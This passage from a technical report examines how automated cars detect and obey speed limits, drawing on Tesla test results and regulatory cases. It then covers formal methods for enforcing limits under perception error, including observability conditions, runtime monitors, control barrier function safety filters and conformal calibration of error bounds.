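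The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which approved the system in April 2026, could in principle settle the matter. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its data. The assessment took more than 18 months.

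This is a far larger programme than Johanna.be's 41 hours, and RDW is independent of Tesla. But RDW gives no result for speed limits, and says it can't always share details because manufacturers supply commercially sensitive information. A thousand test runs might include hundreds of entries into 30 km/h zones or hardly any. The approval doesn't imply a particular accuracy either, since UNECE only requires such a system to "aim to" determine the limit.

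RDW adds that nearly 40,000 Teslas have driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 kilometres per car. A count of incidents may leave out a car that drives at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone without hitting anyone. RDW has asked Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and it told Reuters that it would assess Johanna.be's report in context, according to Carscoops. RDW could most usefully publish the share of 30 km/h zones in which the cars drove faster than 30 km/h.

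### School zones in Australia and the United States

An Australian test also counted interventions, but its result was almost the opposite of Tesla's. After 100 days with Tesla's supervised system, a researcher reported through the University of Queensland (2026) that the drivers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits such as school zones. In one case the car followed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after school had finished.

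Australian and European school zones have different signs, and the software may not have been the same. The drivers may also have had different standards. A driver who wants the car to obey the law will intervene as soon as it passes the limit, while one watching for danger may let it continue. Testers would therefore need to publish the speed at each intervention to make their intervention rates comparable.

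When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using cars with no supervising driver, online videos appeared to show one car using the wrong lane and another speeding. NHTSA asked Tesla for information, according to Carrier Management (2025).

On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened case DP26010, on whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* reports that the case is a review of a petition filed on 23 September, not yet a formal investigation. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to grant or deny it, so a decision is due by about 21 January 2027. If it grants the petition, it will open a defect investigation, which could lead to a recall.

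The case covers 2026 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles while they drive themselves, about 1,000 of them by NHTSA's estimate. So far, AutoSpies lists one report to NHTSA's defects office and three from social media, and the petitioner supplied three videos. Nobody has alleged a crash or an injury. The four reports can show that cars exceeded school-zone limits, but not how often, because nobody has published how many school zones the cars drove through. A video from outside the car also can't show whether the software missed the school limit, treated it as out of hours, or detected it and drove faster anyway.

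NHTSA opened an earlier, broader inquiry, PE25012, on 7 October 2025 to examine traffic violations by Teslas with Full Self-Driving engaged. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 44 complaints. The inquiry concentrates on violations such as running red lights and driving in the wrong lane. Speeding is not among its main subjects, although NHTSA said it might consider other violations if it received evidence of them. The agency has since sent Tesla an information request, which is a demand for data, not a finding. So far, neither case shows how often Tesla's cars misjudge speed limits.

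### What the tests can show about maps and cameras

These tests can't show whether maps or cameras are the better source, because most of the cars use both and the testers saw only the combined result. The Model Y scored 82.6% at changes of limit. A car could get that score by ignoring its camera and following a map that is right 82.6% of the time, or by ignoring its map and following a camera that is right equally often.

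Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was worse, and with LED speed signs. The trouble with LED signs suggests that the camera could not read them. If he is right, the map and the camera failed in different kinds of places, so an overall ranking of the two would not much help an engineer decide which to trust on a particular road. The EU's sign test comes closer to testing the camera alone, because the signs are missing from the map, but it takes place in good visibility and also allows a car to learn the limit from other vehicles.

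To separate the sources, testers would have to record the map's limit, the camera's limit and the limit the car used every time the limit changed. Puthon and colleagues did something close to this in 2011 when they scored the map, the camera and the combination separately on the same routes. Manufacturers could do it today from their own logs, and a regulator could ask for the results as part of an approval.

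Such a log would also help explain why the software's speed limit changed from 30 to 50 in Brussels. If the change usually came at a junction, the software was probably treating a zone sign as an ordinary speed sign, whose limit ends there. If it came in the middle of a street where the map had 50, the software was probably using the map's limit instead of the one the camera had just read correctly from a sign.

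## When incomplete evidence is enough to enforce a limit

A controller can obey a limit without identifying which limit applies if it can choose an action that is legal in every situation consistent with its sensor data. For example, if a parked van may be hiding a 30 km/h sign, a car that drives at 30 km/h complies whether or not the sign is there. Driving slowly does not help a car that has turned into a one-way street if its sensor data does not show which way the street runs, because each direction of travel is illegal in one of the two possible cases.

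### The argument

1. A controller chooses its command from what it has observed so far, together with its map, its memory and its own earlier commands.
2. It can therefore treat two situations differently only if they have given it different observations.
3. A 30 zone whose only sign is behind the van and a 50 street with no sign can give it the same observations.
4. To guarantee compliance, it must comply in every situation that its observations leave open, because any of them may be the real one.
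5. It can therefore guarantee compliance only if at least one action complies in all of them.

In symbols, the condition is

⋂ { *A*(*s*) : *s* ∈ *K*(*h*) } ≠ ∅.

Here *h* is the history, which under the first premise is all the information the controller has. *K*(*h*) is the set of all situations consistent with that history. For each situation *s* in *K*(*h*), *A*(*s*) is the set of actions that comply. The intersection, written ⋂, contains only the actions that comply in every one of these situations, and "≠ ∅" means that there is at least one such action. At the van, *K*(*h*) contains two situations. One permits speeds from 0 to 50 and the other speeds from 0 to 30, so the intersection is 0 to 30.

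*Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) studies games in which a controller plays against surroundings that it can't fully see. Choosing actions at random helps the controller reach some goals, but if the goal is to avoid a bad state forever, a random strategy is certain to succeed only where one that makes no random choices would be too.

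An action belongs in *A*(*s*) only if it also leaves the car able to comply later. Ten metres before a 30 zone, 50 km/h is still legal, but a car that brakes gently will cross the boundary too fast. The condition must also hold at every later moment. After each command, the controller moves every situation in *K*(*h*) forward and deletes those that the new observation contradicts. The controller needs memory to do this, because a zone sign that the car read several corners ago still rules out some situations.

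The guarantee is only as good as the set *K*(*h*). If the software treats "no sign detected" as proof that there is no sign, it deletes the 30 zone from the set, and the formula then allows 50. Training can also cause a controller to lose safety-relevant information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes hardware experiments with controllers that compress camera images into an internal state. Some of these states lacked the information needed to determine whether the current situation was safe, and accurate prediction of the camera images was not enough to prevent this. The experiments took place in controlled settings, but they point to a problem specific to learned controllers, which may merge situations that their sensor data could have distinguished.

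### Nested and non-nested limits

Any speed allowed under a maximum limit of 20 is also allowed under a higher one. The speeds allowed under every plausible limit are therefore those allowed under the lowest, and there are always some. A car that always uses the lowest plausible limit as its set speed will comply with the real limit, provided the real limit is among those it considers plausible.

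Other limits don't line up in this way:

| Situations the car cannot tell apart | Permitted in the first | Permitted in the second | Permitted in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 street, or 30 zone | 0–50 km/h | 0–30 km/h | 0–30 km/h |
| School bus with its stop arm folded, or extended | Wait or pass | Wait | Wait |
| Motorway with a minimum of 70 and a maximum of 120, or service road with a limit of 50 | 70–120 km/h | 0–50 km/h | Nothing |
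| One-way street running north, or south, where the car may not stop | Drive north | Drive south | Nothing |

Limits that are not nested can still overlap. If the service road had a limit of 90, any speed from 70 to 90 would comply on both roads. In the last row, the car could stop and wait for help if stopping were not banned. When no action is sure to comply, the designer can only decide in advance which rule the car should risk breaking.

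Steering is a good test because turning left can be safe where turning right is not, and vice versa. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, simulated a small robot that stood in for an aircraft taxiing by camera. A neural network classified each image as one of 15 combinations of position and heading. The team made it output a set of combinations large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A shield, a component that removes unsafe actions, let the robot go left, right or straight only if the action was acceptable for every combination in the set.

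Requiring higher confidence made the sets larger. Fewer runs then failed because the robot left the taxiway or turned too far, but the robot got stuck more often because no action suited every possibility in the set. At 95% confidence, it completed more runs than a robot whose shield used a single estimate, but at 99% and above it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

The 95% figure applies to only one image at a time. Over 30 independent images, the chance that every set contains the truth is about 21% (0.95³⁰), although a single miss need not cause a failure. The figure also holds only for images like those used to calibrate the network. If the calibration data included no parked vans, an engineer can infer little from the figure about signs hidden behind them.

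### Observability in supervisory control

Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s. In supervisory control theory, a supervisor can observe only some of a machine's events and can forbid only some of them. The classic paper on the subject is Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) restates its observability condition. Suppose two permitted histories look the same to the supervisor. If the specification allows an event that the supervisor could forbid after one history, it must also allow that event after the other, provided the event is possible there. A supervisor can achieve exactly the specified behavior if and only if the specification meets this condition and controllability, which roughly means that the supervisor can prevent every forbidden event.

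"Drive at up to the legal limit on every street" fails the observability test at the van, because it allows 50 after one history and forbids it after another that looks the same to the car. "Never exceed 30 on any street that looks like this" passes. The theorem is about achieving everything a specification permits, which is stricter than finding one compliant action. A car may therefore be able to obey a limit perfectly without being able to do everything the limit permits.

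There may also be no single best compromise. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, explain that two specifications can each be observable while their combination is not. For example, a fleet operator could keep its cars out of every district with 30 zones and let them drive at 50 elsewhere, or let them in everywhere and hold them to 30. Each policy permits something the other forbids, and a car that can't tell which kind of district it is in can't be allowed both.

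Tong and Cai extend the theory to supervisors that can force an event, as an automatic brake does. Such a supervisor must force the same event after all histories that look alike to its sensors, so a brake that protects the hidden 30 zone also slows the car on the 50 street. They also show that a supervisor may be able to enforce either of two rules but not both together, even if it sees everything. For example, it could enforce a ban on stopping or a ban on driving on, but not both.

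The classical condition is all or nothing, whereas a camera may detect nine signs in ten. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper, put numbers on the cases in between. They study a gate that decides which of a controller's proposed actions may reach the vehicle. For two situations that require different decisions, they prove that

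α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In this formula, α is the gate's risk of approving a forbidden action, and β is how often it fails to approve the useful one. The quantity δ measures how well the evidence separates the two situations, from 0 if they always look the same to 1 if they never do.

When a van hides the sign, δ is 0. If the gate lets the car drive at 50 on 90% of the real 50 streets, it will do the same in at least 90% of the 30 zones with a hidden sign. The invented camera misses 10% of entry signs and reports a false sign on 1% of other streets. Its δ is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, so α and β must add up to at least 11%. A gate that simply follows the camera's reports already reaches this minimum, with errors of 10% and 1%, so no learned controller can get a lower sum from the same reports.

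Wan and colleagues also explain why the gate should work out the permitted set before it evaluates any proposal. Suppose it tests proposals one at a time and wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones. A controller that keeps proposing bad actions until one passes will succeed 40% of the time within ten independent attempts, and 92% within fifty.

### What a monitor can enforce at all

Even a monitor that sees everything cannot enforce some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. They can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. The monitor must be able to recognise a violation after a finite time, and nothing later may undo it. A speed limit is a safety property, but a requirement that the car eventually reach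 its destination is not, because an unfinished journey might still succeed.

Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for some time after a failure by refusing every login. But it can't enforce a rule that every request must get an answer within three time units, because it can stop the program but not the clock.

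A monitor can enforce "Stay stopped until the bus's stop arm retracts" just by blocking the command to move, as with the login ban. "Clear the level crossing within ten seconds" is like the deadline, because no monitor can make the queue ahead move. A minimum speed is difficult for the same reason. Schneider's monitors stop the program as a last resort, but stopping the car would itself break the rule.

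Speed limits have a little of this problem too, because a car can't slow down instantly. If a school sign lights up and lowers the limit to 30 just as a car passes it at 50, the car will break the limit until it has slowed down. Only a car already driving at 30 or less is sure to comply.

Schneider points out that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but may ban harmless behaviour. Keeping a car to the lowest plausible speed limit is one such stricter rule. In the extreme case, the rule permits nothing at all, so the car can never be driven.

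### The price of a guarantee

In the invented town of 1,000 streets, a camera that misses 10% of entry signs detects no sign on 812 streets, of which 20 are 30 km/h zones. A car that drives at 30 on all 812 complies in those 20 zones but drives needlessly slowly on the other 792. A kilometre takes 120 seconds at 30 km/h and 72 seconds at 50, so if each street is a kilometre long, the car loses about ten and a half hours. If unsigned 20 km/h residential streets are also plausible, the car has to drive at 20 everywhere, and each kilometre takes three minutes.

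The alternative is to accept some risk of speeding and weigh it against the delay. Suppose somebody judges speeding through a 30 zone to be 20 times as costly as driving needlessly slowly on a 50 street. Let *p* be the chance that the car is in a 30 zone, and let needless slowness cost 1 unit. Keeping to 50 has an expected cost of 20*p*, and slowing to 30 has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Keeping to 50 is cheaper when

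20*p* < 1 − *p*, or *p* < 1/21 ≈ 4.8%.

For any other cost ratio *r*, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*). The table applies this rule to the probabilities calculated for the hidden sign.

| Entry signs the camera misses | Chance of a 30 zone | Cost of keeping to 50 | Cost of slowing to 30 | Cheaper choice | Ratio at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.49 | 0.98 | Keep to 50 | 39.6 |
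| 40% | 9.2% | 1.83 | 0.91 | Slow to 30 | 9.9 |
| 100% (van in the way) | 20.2% | 4.03 | 0.80 | Slow to 30 | 4.0 |

With these numbers, a car whose camera misses more than about 20% of entry signs should slow down on every street where it sees no sign. A camera that misses fewer signs therefore saves time as well as reducing speeding.

The rule lowers the average loss but doesn't guarantee that the car will keep to the limit on any particular street. With the better camera, the car still drives at 50 through 20 of the town's 200 zones. If the signs in those zones are permanently hard to see, it will be the same 20 zones every day.

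### Who chooses the ratio

The figure of 20 is a judgement about how to weigh delay against danger, and no measurement can settle it. Driving faster saves passengers time but puts most of the risk on people on the pavement. A manufacturer that chose 5 instead of 20 would raise the threshold to 16.7%, and its cars would keep to 50 in the 9.2% case.

The law may not leave this choice to the manufacturer. A speed limit applies however unlikely it seemed to the driver, so a car that followed the 4.8% rule perfectly would still be speeding in those 20 zones. This is a strong objection to using the rule as a defence after the fact, but a weaker one to using it in design, because any car that sometimes drives faster than the lowest plausible limit already accepts some risk of speeding. UNECE's requirement that an assisted system "aim to" determine the limit allows for such errors. If a car keeps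 to 50 when its estimated probability of a 30 zone is 9.2%, its designers have in effect set the ratio below 9.9, whether or not they wrote it down. It would be better for a regulator to set the ratio, or at least to make manufacturers disclose it.

Driving at the lowest plausible limit always complies with the law if the law sets only maximum speeds, but it isn't always safest, as when a car brakes suddenly on a motorway for an exit sign. The threshold calculation can include this danger. If traffic close behind makes needless slowness three times as harmful, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 13% (3/23), and the car should keep to 50 in the 9.2% case. Gradual braking reduces the danger, so a large allowance for it is hard to justify on a quiet residential street. If the law also forbids driving needlessly slowly, the speeds permitted under a lower limit are no longer all permitted under a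 higher one, and driving at 30 on a 50 street might itself be an offence.

### Looking again before committing

Often the car can gather more evidence before deciding. Suppose 30 zones in this town usually have a second sign on the left-hand pavement, which comes into view just beyond the van, and the camera detects it at 90% of zone entrances. The car slows to 30 for the 40 metres past the van, which adds about two seconds, plus the time to brake and accelerate. If it detects a sign, it stays at 30. If it doesn't, the chance of a 30 zone falls from 20.2% to about 2.5%, and it can return to 50.

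Looking more helps only if what the car sees could differ between the two situations. If the van hides the only sign from every point on the road, δ stays at 0, and Wan and colleagues' result implies that no way of gathering evidence from the road will make the car both reliable and useful there. The car needs a map, a message from the road authority or a lower speed.

A car can also seek evidence by asking a remote assistant, but the answer can be wrong. One assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. The car had already stopped, so it could have waited for a second opinion with little downside. Entering a one-way street the wrong way is harder to reverse, so the car has to look for the sign before it turns. Once it is in the street, it may have no lawful way to continue.

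## Safety filters that allow for perception error

At the parked van, a cautious designer would lower the set speed to 30 km/h, but the learned controller may still command 40 km/h. A safety filter sits between the controller and the throttle, brakes and steering, and changes any command that would break the limit. The filter needs an estimate of the car's state, such as its speed and its distance from the zone, but not access to the network's weights. The estimate comes from the car's own sensors, so the filter has to leave a margin for their errors.

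### Backup controllers and shields

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, for control software too complex to verify. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple controller that engineers can verify stands by. A switch hands control to the simple controller if the next command would take the system out of the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits.

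If the simple controller just stays in its lane and brakes at 2 m/s², the car needs 31 metres to slow from 50 km/h to 30 km/h. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car covers 1.4 metres between checks, so the switch has to act at least 32 metres before the zone. But switching discards everything the learned controller was doing, including steering that may have been better than the backup's, even though its speed was too high.

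A shield is more selective because it removes only the unsafe actions. Shields suit controllers with a few distinct actions, such as left, right and straight. For commands that vary continuously, such as throttle and brake, engineers often use a control barrier function.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function *h* assigns each state a number that is positive within the limit, zero exactly at it and negative beyond it. (In this section *h* no longer stands for the history of observations.) For a car already inside a zone with detected limit *d*, the simplest choice is *h* = *d* − *v*, where *v* is the car's speed. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition of the form

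ḣ ≥ −γ*h*.

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes, and γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Other increasing functions of *h* can replace γ*h*.

With γ at 0.5 per second, a car doing 28 km/h in a 30 km/h zone has *h* = 2, so *h* may shrink, and the car may speed up, by at most 1 km/h each second. At 29 km/h the car may gain at most 0.5 km/h each second, and at 30 km/h it may not speed up at all, so it approaches the limit without passing it. Earlier barrier methods did not let *h* shrink at all, so a car doing 20 km/h in the same zone could never speed up.

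If *h* is negative, the condition requires it to rise. A car travelling at 40 km/h when an electronic sign changes the limit to 30 km/h has *h* = −10 and must initially slow by at least 5 km/h per second.

A car approaching a zone has to slow down before the limit changes, so its barrier function must include the distance:

*h* = *d*² + 2*bs* − *v*².

Here *s* is the distance to the zone in metres, *b* is the braking the designer is willing to use, and speeds are in metres per second. At *h* = 0, the car is at the highest speed from which braking at *b* can slow it to *d* by the time it reaches the boundary.

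The filter then looks for the smallest change to the controller's command that satisfies the condition. In general form, it chooses the command *u* that

minimises ½‖*u* − *u*_c‖², subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −γ*h*(*x*).

The learned controller's command is *u*_c, and ‖*u* − *u*_c‖ is the size of the change to it. The state *x* contains all the information about the vehicle that the filter needs, here *s* and *v*. The function *f*(*x*) describes how the state changes when the command is zero, and *g*(*x*) describes how much each unit of command adds to that change. The gradient ∇*h*(*x*) lists how fast *h* rises with each part of the state, so the left-hand side of the constraint is ḣ. Engineers call this problem a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise is squared and the constraint is linear in *u*.

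For the car, the command is its acceleration *a*, and the constraint becomes

*a* ≤ γ*h* / 2*v* − *b*.

If the controller requests less than this, the filter passes the request on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the right-hand side. The table gives that value for a car approaching a 30 km/h zone at 50 km/h, with *b* = 2 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second. Negative values mean braking.

| Distance to the zone (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
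|---|---|
| 60 | 0.10 |
| 50 | −0.62 |
| 40 | −1.34 |
| 30 | −2.06 |

The filter starts to slow this car about 59 metres before the zone. With γ at 2, it would start at 38 metres and brake more abruptly. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) note in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that another family of filters, based on a set of safe states, typically intervenes only at the edge of that set. For this car, the edge is at 31 metres, the last possible point to start braking. Their design turns such a set into a barrier function, so one parameter controls how aggressively the filter intervenes.

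A quadratic program can enforce several limits at once and treat some goals as less binding than others. In one of Ames and colleagues' examples, a car on cruise control must keep a safe distance from the car ahead, which is a hard constraint, but the program may sacrifice the chosen speed. However, hard constraints can conflict. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, warn that the program may have no solution when the safety condition requires more than the actuators can deliver. This happens in the last row of the table if the car can't brake harder than 2 m/s². For systems with linear dynamics, they derive tests that an engineer can use to check in advance where a solution exists.

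### How far ahead the car must know the limit

A car with braking deceleration *b* needs a distance of (*v*² − *d*²) / 2*b* to slow from speed *v* to speed *d*. The designer has to add the distance the car covers before the brakes respond and the largest error in its estimated distance to the sign. The table uses a deceleration of 2 m/s², a delay of half a second and an error of 5 metres.

| | 50 to 30 km/h | 120 to 80 km/h |
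|---|---|---|
| Braking (m) | 31 | 154 |
| Delay (m) | 7 | 17 |
| Position error (m) | 5 | 5 |
| Total (m) | 43 | 176 |

Qualcomm's detector can find a sign at 200 metres, but the system treats any sign more than 100 metres away as irrelevant. A car driving through town at 50 km/h that first acts on a sign at 100 metres has 57 metres to spare, or about four seconds.

On the motorway, the car is 76 metres short of the distance it needs to brake as planned. After the delay and the allowance for error, 78 metres remain for braking, and the car would pass the 80 km/h sign at about 102 km/h. To comply, it would have to brake at 3.9 m/s², nearly twice as hard as planned. If it could act on the sign at 200 metres, it would have only 0.7 seconds to spare, and it would have to read the number from an image little larger than 10 by 10 pixels. A map avoids this problem for any limit it lists correctly.

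A speed-limit reading that arrives soon enough for a driver's display can arrive far too late for a safety filter. The EU's sign test lets a car display a new limit up to two seconds after passing the sign. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in two seconds. Braking to the new limit would take another 31 metres, so the car would be over the limit for 59 metres.

### Adding the perception error

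The barrier condition uses the true state, but the filter has only an estimate. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) shows how to tighten the condition so that any control input that satisfies the tightened version at the estimate also satisfies the original at the true state.

Write *A*(*x*) for the part of ḣ that doesn't depend on the command, ∇*h* · *f*, and *B*(*x*) for the effect of each unit of command, ∇*h* · *g*. The car is safe if, at the true state *x*,

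*A*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u* + γ*h*(*x*) ≥ 0.

The filter knows the estimate *x̂*, which lies within a distance ε of *x*. Suppose that *A* changes by at most *K*₁ for each unit of error in the state, γ*h* by at most *K*₂ and *B* by at most *K*₃. Moving from the estimate to the true state can then lower the left-hand side by at most ε*K*₁ + ε*K*₂ + ε*K*₃‖*u*‖. If the filter subtracts this worst case beforehand, whatever remains is safe:

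*A*(*x̂*) + *B*(*x̂*)*u* + γ*h*(*x̂*) − ε(*K*₁ + *K*₂ + *K*₃‖*u*‖) ≥ 0.

With ε at zero, this is the ordinary barrier condition. As ε grows, fewer commands satisfy it.

In the zone example, suppose the car measures its speed exactly but its distance estimate may be off by up to 10 metres. *A* and *B* depend only on speed, so *K*₁ and *K*₃ are zero and the whole correction comes from *K*₂. This correction has the same effect as moving the zone 10 metres closer. If the car estimates that the zone is 50 metres away, it must brake as if the distance were 40 metres, at 1.34 m/s² instead of 0.62 m/s². At an estimated 40 metres, it would have to brake at 2.06 m/s², so if its brakes are limited to 2 m/s², it has no permitted command.

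The term with ‖*u*‖ can also rule out every command, even with unlimited brakes and steering, because stronger commands carry larger uncertainty. If ε*K*₃ is larger than the size of *B*(*x̂*), each extra unit of command may do more harm than good, and the filter can approve a command only if the vehicle would be safe without acting. For example, a car heading toward a pole should steer left if it is slightly left of the pole and right if it is slightly right. When the position error covers both possibilities, the sign of *B* is unknown, and no amount of steering is certain to help.

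Dean and colleagues demonstrated their filter on a simulated Segway. They note that engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter break the safety condition at a large penalty in the score. The program then always has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe.

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, point out that a valid measurement-robust barrier function may not exist even where an ordinary one does, and that finding one gets harder as the error grows. They compared filters on a simulated drone flying past an obstacle, with 1,000 flights for each filter and error level. An ordinary barrier filter collided in 0.1% of flights with small errors and in 17.7% when the errors were three times as large. A filter that evaluates the barrier condition at the estimated state and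 adjusts its margin to the error had no collisions with the small errors but collided in 15.7% of flights with the large ones.

Another filter looked for a command that was safe in every state the error allowed. It had no collisions, but it ran out of time in 2% of flights with large errors and took 45 milliseconds per decision, about a hundred times as long as the ordinary filter. In a simpler simulation, this kind of filter also had trouble choosing a way around the obstacle.

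Rober and colleagues' own design compromises by assuming the worst case for *A* and γ*h* but evaluating *B* only at the estimate, so it doesn't have to find one steering direction that suits every possible state. The filter can then check whether the command it chose is safe throughout the error range. A faster version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which removes the formal guarantee. Neither version had a collision in the drone tests, but a thousand flights without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%.

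The faster version also ran on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten runs with this filter and in seven of ten with an ordinary barrier filter. If the two filters were equally good, there would still be about a 10% chance that all three collisions happened with the ordinary one, so the hardware result is weak evidence by itself.

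### Where the error bound comes from

These filters rely on ε, but a neural network doesn't come with an error specification. One way to supply it is a perception contract, which specifies what the perception software may report in each true state. For example, a contract for the approach to a zone might specify that in daylight without fog, when a sign is 20 to 60 metres away, the reported distance is within 5 metres of the true distance.

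*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) sets two requirements for a contract. The first, called conformance, is that the perception software's actual outputs always stay within the stated range in the stated conditions. The second is that the controller keeps the vehicle safe whichever output in that range it receives.

While driving, the car has only the reported distance, so it must use the contract to infer which true distances are possible. If the camera reports 50 metres, the true distance is between 45 and 55. Miao and colleagues' method then chooses a command for the riskiest state in that range, which is 45 metres. This works if a command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others.

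The method was tested in a simulator on cars that followed a lane and another vehicle. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With real perception software, only the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe, and in the other 45 the car left its lane or collided. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the corrected drives took on average 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception.

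In the other 12 scenarios the contract did not hold, because the true state lay outside the range. The team had learned the range from about 5,000 examples, and on new data it contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The proof that the car stays safe assumes that the contract holds, so it did not apply in more than a quarter of the difficult scenarios. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns a contract from data faces this problem.

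### Calibrating the bound

Conformal prediction gives a learned error bound a stated reliability. Suppose a team photographs signs from 99 measured distances and compares each camera estimate with the measured distance. The team sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, it sets ε to the error at position 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95, which might be 4.1 metres.

If the next image comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of falling in the lowest 95. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve, and it doesn't require understanding how the network works.

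Higher coverage requires more images, at least 19 for a 95% bound and at least 99 for a 99% bound. With fewer images, the position in the list that sets the bound would fall past the largest error.

When some images are much harder than others, a fixed bound is larger than necessary for the easy ones. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, describe a standard refinement in which the team divides each error by the software's uncertainty score for that image and calibrates the ratio instead. If the 95th ratio is 2, the bound is 3 metres for a clear image with a score of 1.5 and 8 metres for a rainy one with a score of 4.

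Coverage is an average over all the images. If 5% of them are foggy, a bound that fails in every foggy image and holds in all the others still has 95% coverage.

### From one image to a whole drive

A camera that takes ten images a second records 18,000 in half an hour. With 95% coverage, the bound will fail on about 900 of them on average. A single failure may do little harm, because a car can hardly change its speed in a tenth of a second. But failures tend to occur together. Ten seconds of glare can cause a hundred in a row, and in that time the car can drive past the start of a zone.

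A team could keep the chance of any failure during the drive below 5%, without assuming independence, by setting a much stricter bound that allows each image a failure rate of only 0.05 / 18,000, or about 3 in a million. That would require around 360,000 calibration images, and the resulting bound would probably be so large that the car would have to drive very slowly. Alternatively, the team could calibrate on whole drives by recording the largest error in each of 99 drives and using the 95th smallest of those as the bound. The bound would then hold throughout a new drive with 95% probability, provided the new drive resembles the others.

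That condition is hard to meet because the filter changes how the vehicle moves. Suppose a bound holds for 99% of images from the middle of the lane but only 70% of images from near its edge. If 5% of the calibration images come from near the edge, overall coverage is 97.6%. A filter that gives parked vans more room might put the car near the edge 40% of the time. Coverage would then fall to 87.4%, even with the same camera and network.

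Miao and colleagues' results may contain an example. Nine of their 12 failures involved the same steering controller. The correction made only 6 of 15 unsafe scenarios safe with that controller, but all 15 with another, in the same weather and with the same perception software. The controllers may differ in how much error they tolerate, but each also takes the car through a different series of views.

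### Taxiing by camera

Scarbro and colleagues faced both problems with their taxiing robot, whose shield relies on calibrated sets of possible positions and headings. They had 5,500 images from random places on the simulated taxiway and used 825 of them (15%) for calibration. That is enough for a 95% bound, but at their strictest setting, 99.5%, a single threshold would depend on the fourth-largest of the 825 scores.

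Scarbro and colleagues explain that the calibration images should also come from the situations the shielded robot encounters. But a team needs calibrated sets before it can build the shield. The researchers suggest repeating a cycle in which the team calibrates, drives with the shield in simulation and collects new images for the next calibration. They leave for future work whether this would produce the guarantee they want.

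Even perfect perception would not remove the build-up of risk over many steps. Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for that case. If the shield allows an action only when the risk of later reaching an unsafe state is at most λ, then the risk over *n* steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ,

as long as the robot starts safely and always has an action available. The lowest λ in their experiments was 0.1. Over 30 steps, the longest run they analysed, the formula gives 96%, which is hardly a guarantee at all. The real risk may be far lower, but a designer who wanted to promise less than 3% would need a λ of about 0.001. So strict a shield would leave the robot with no permitted action more often.

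A robot with no permitted action could take another picture, stop or alert a person. The team treated this choice as outside the scope of its work and counted a stuck robot as neither a success nor a crash. The choice matters on a real taxiway, where stopping may not be safe. The model also included a small chance that wind or faulty actuators would turn the robot when the controller had told it to go straight, so the results cover errors in movement as well as perception. They don't cover a real aircraft, which is much heavier than the robot and takes longer to turn or stop.

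Miao and colleagues report that researchers have also used a concept related to the perception contract to analyse camera-guided aircraft taxiing. The aim is to find what perception must get right for the aircraft to stay on the taxiway with a given probability.

### Margins that change with the view

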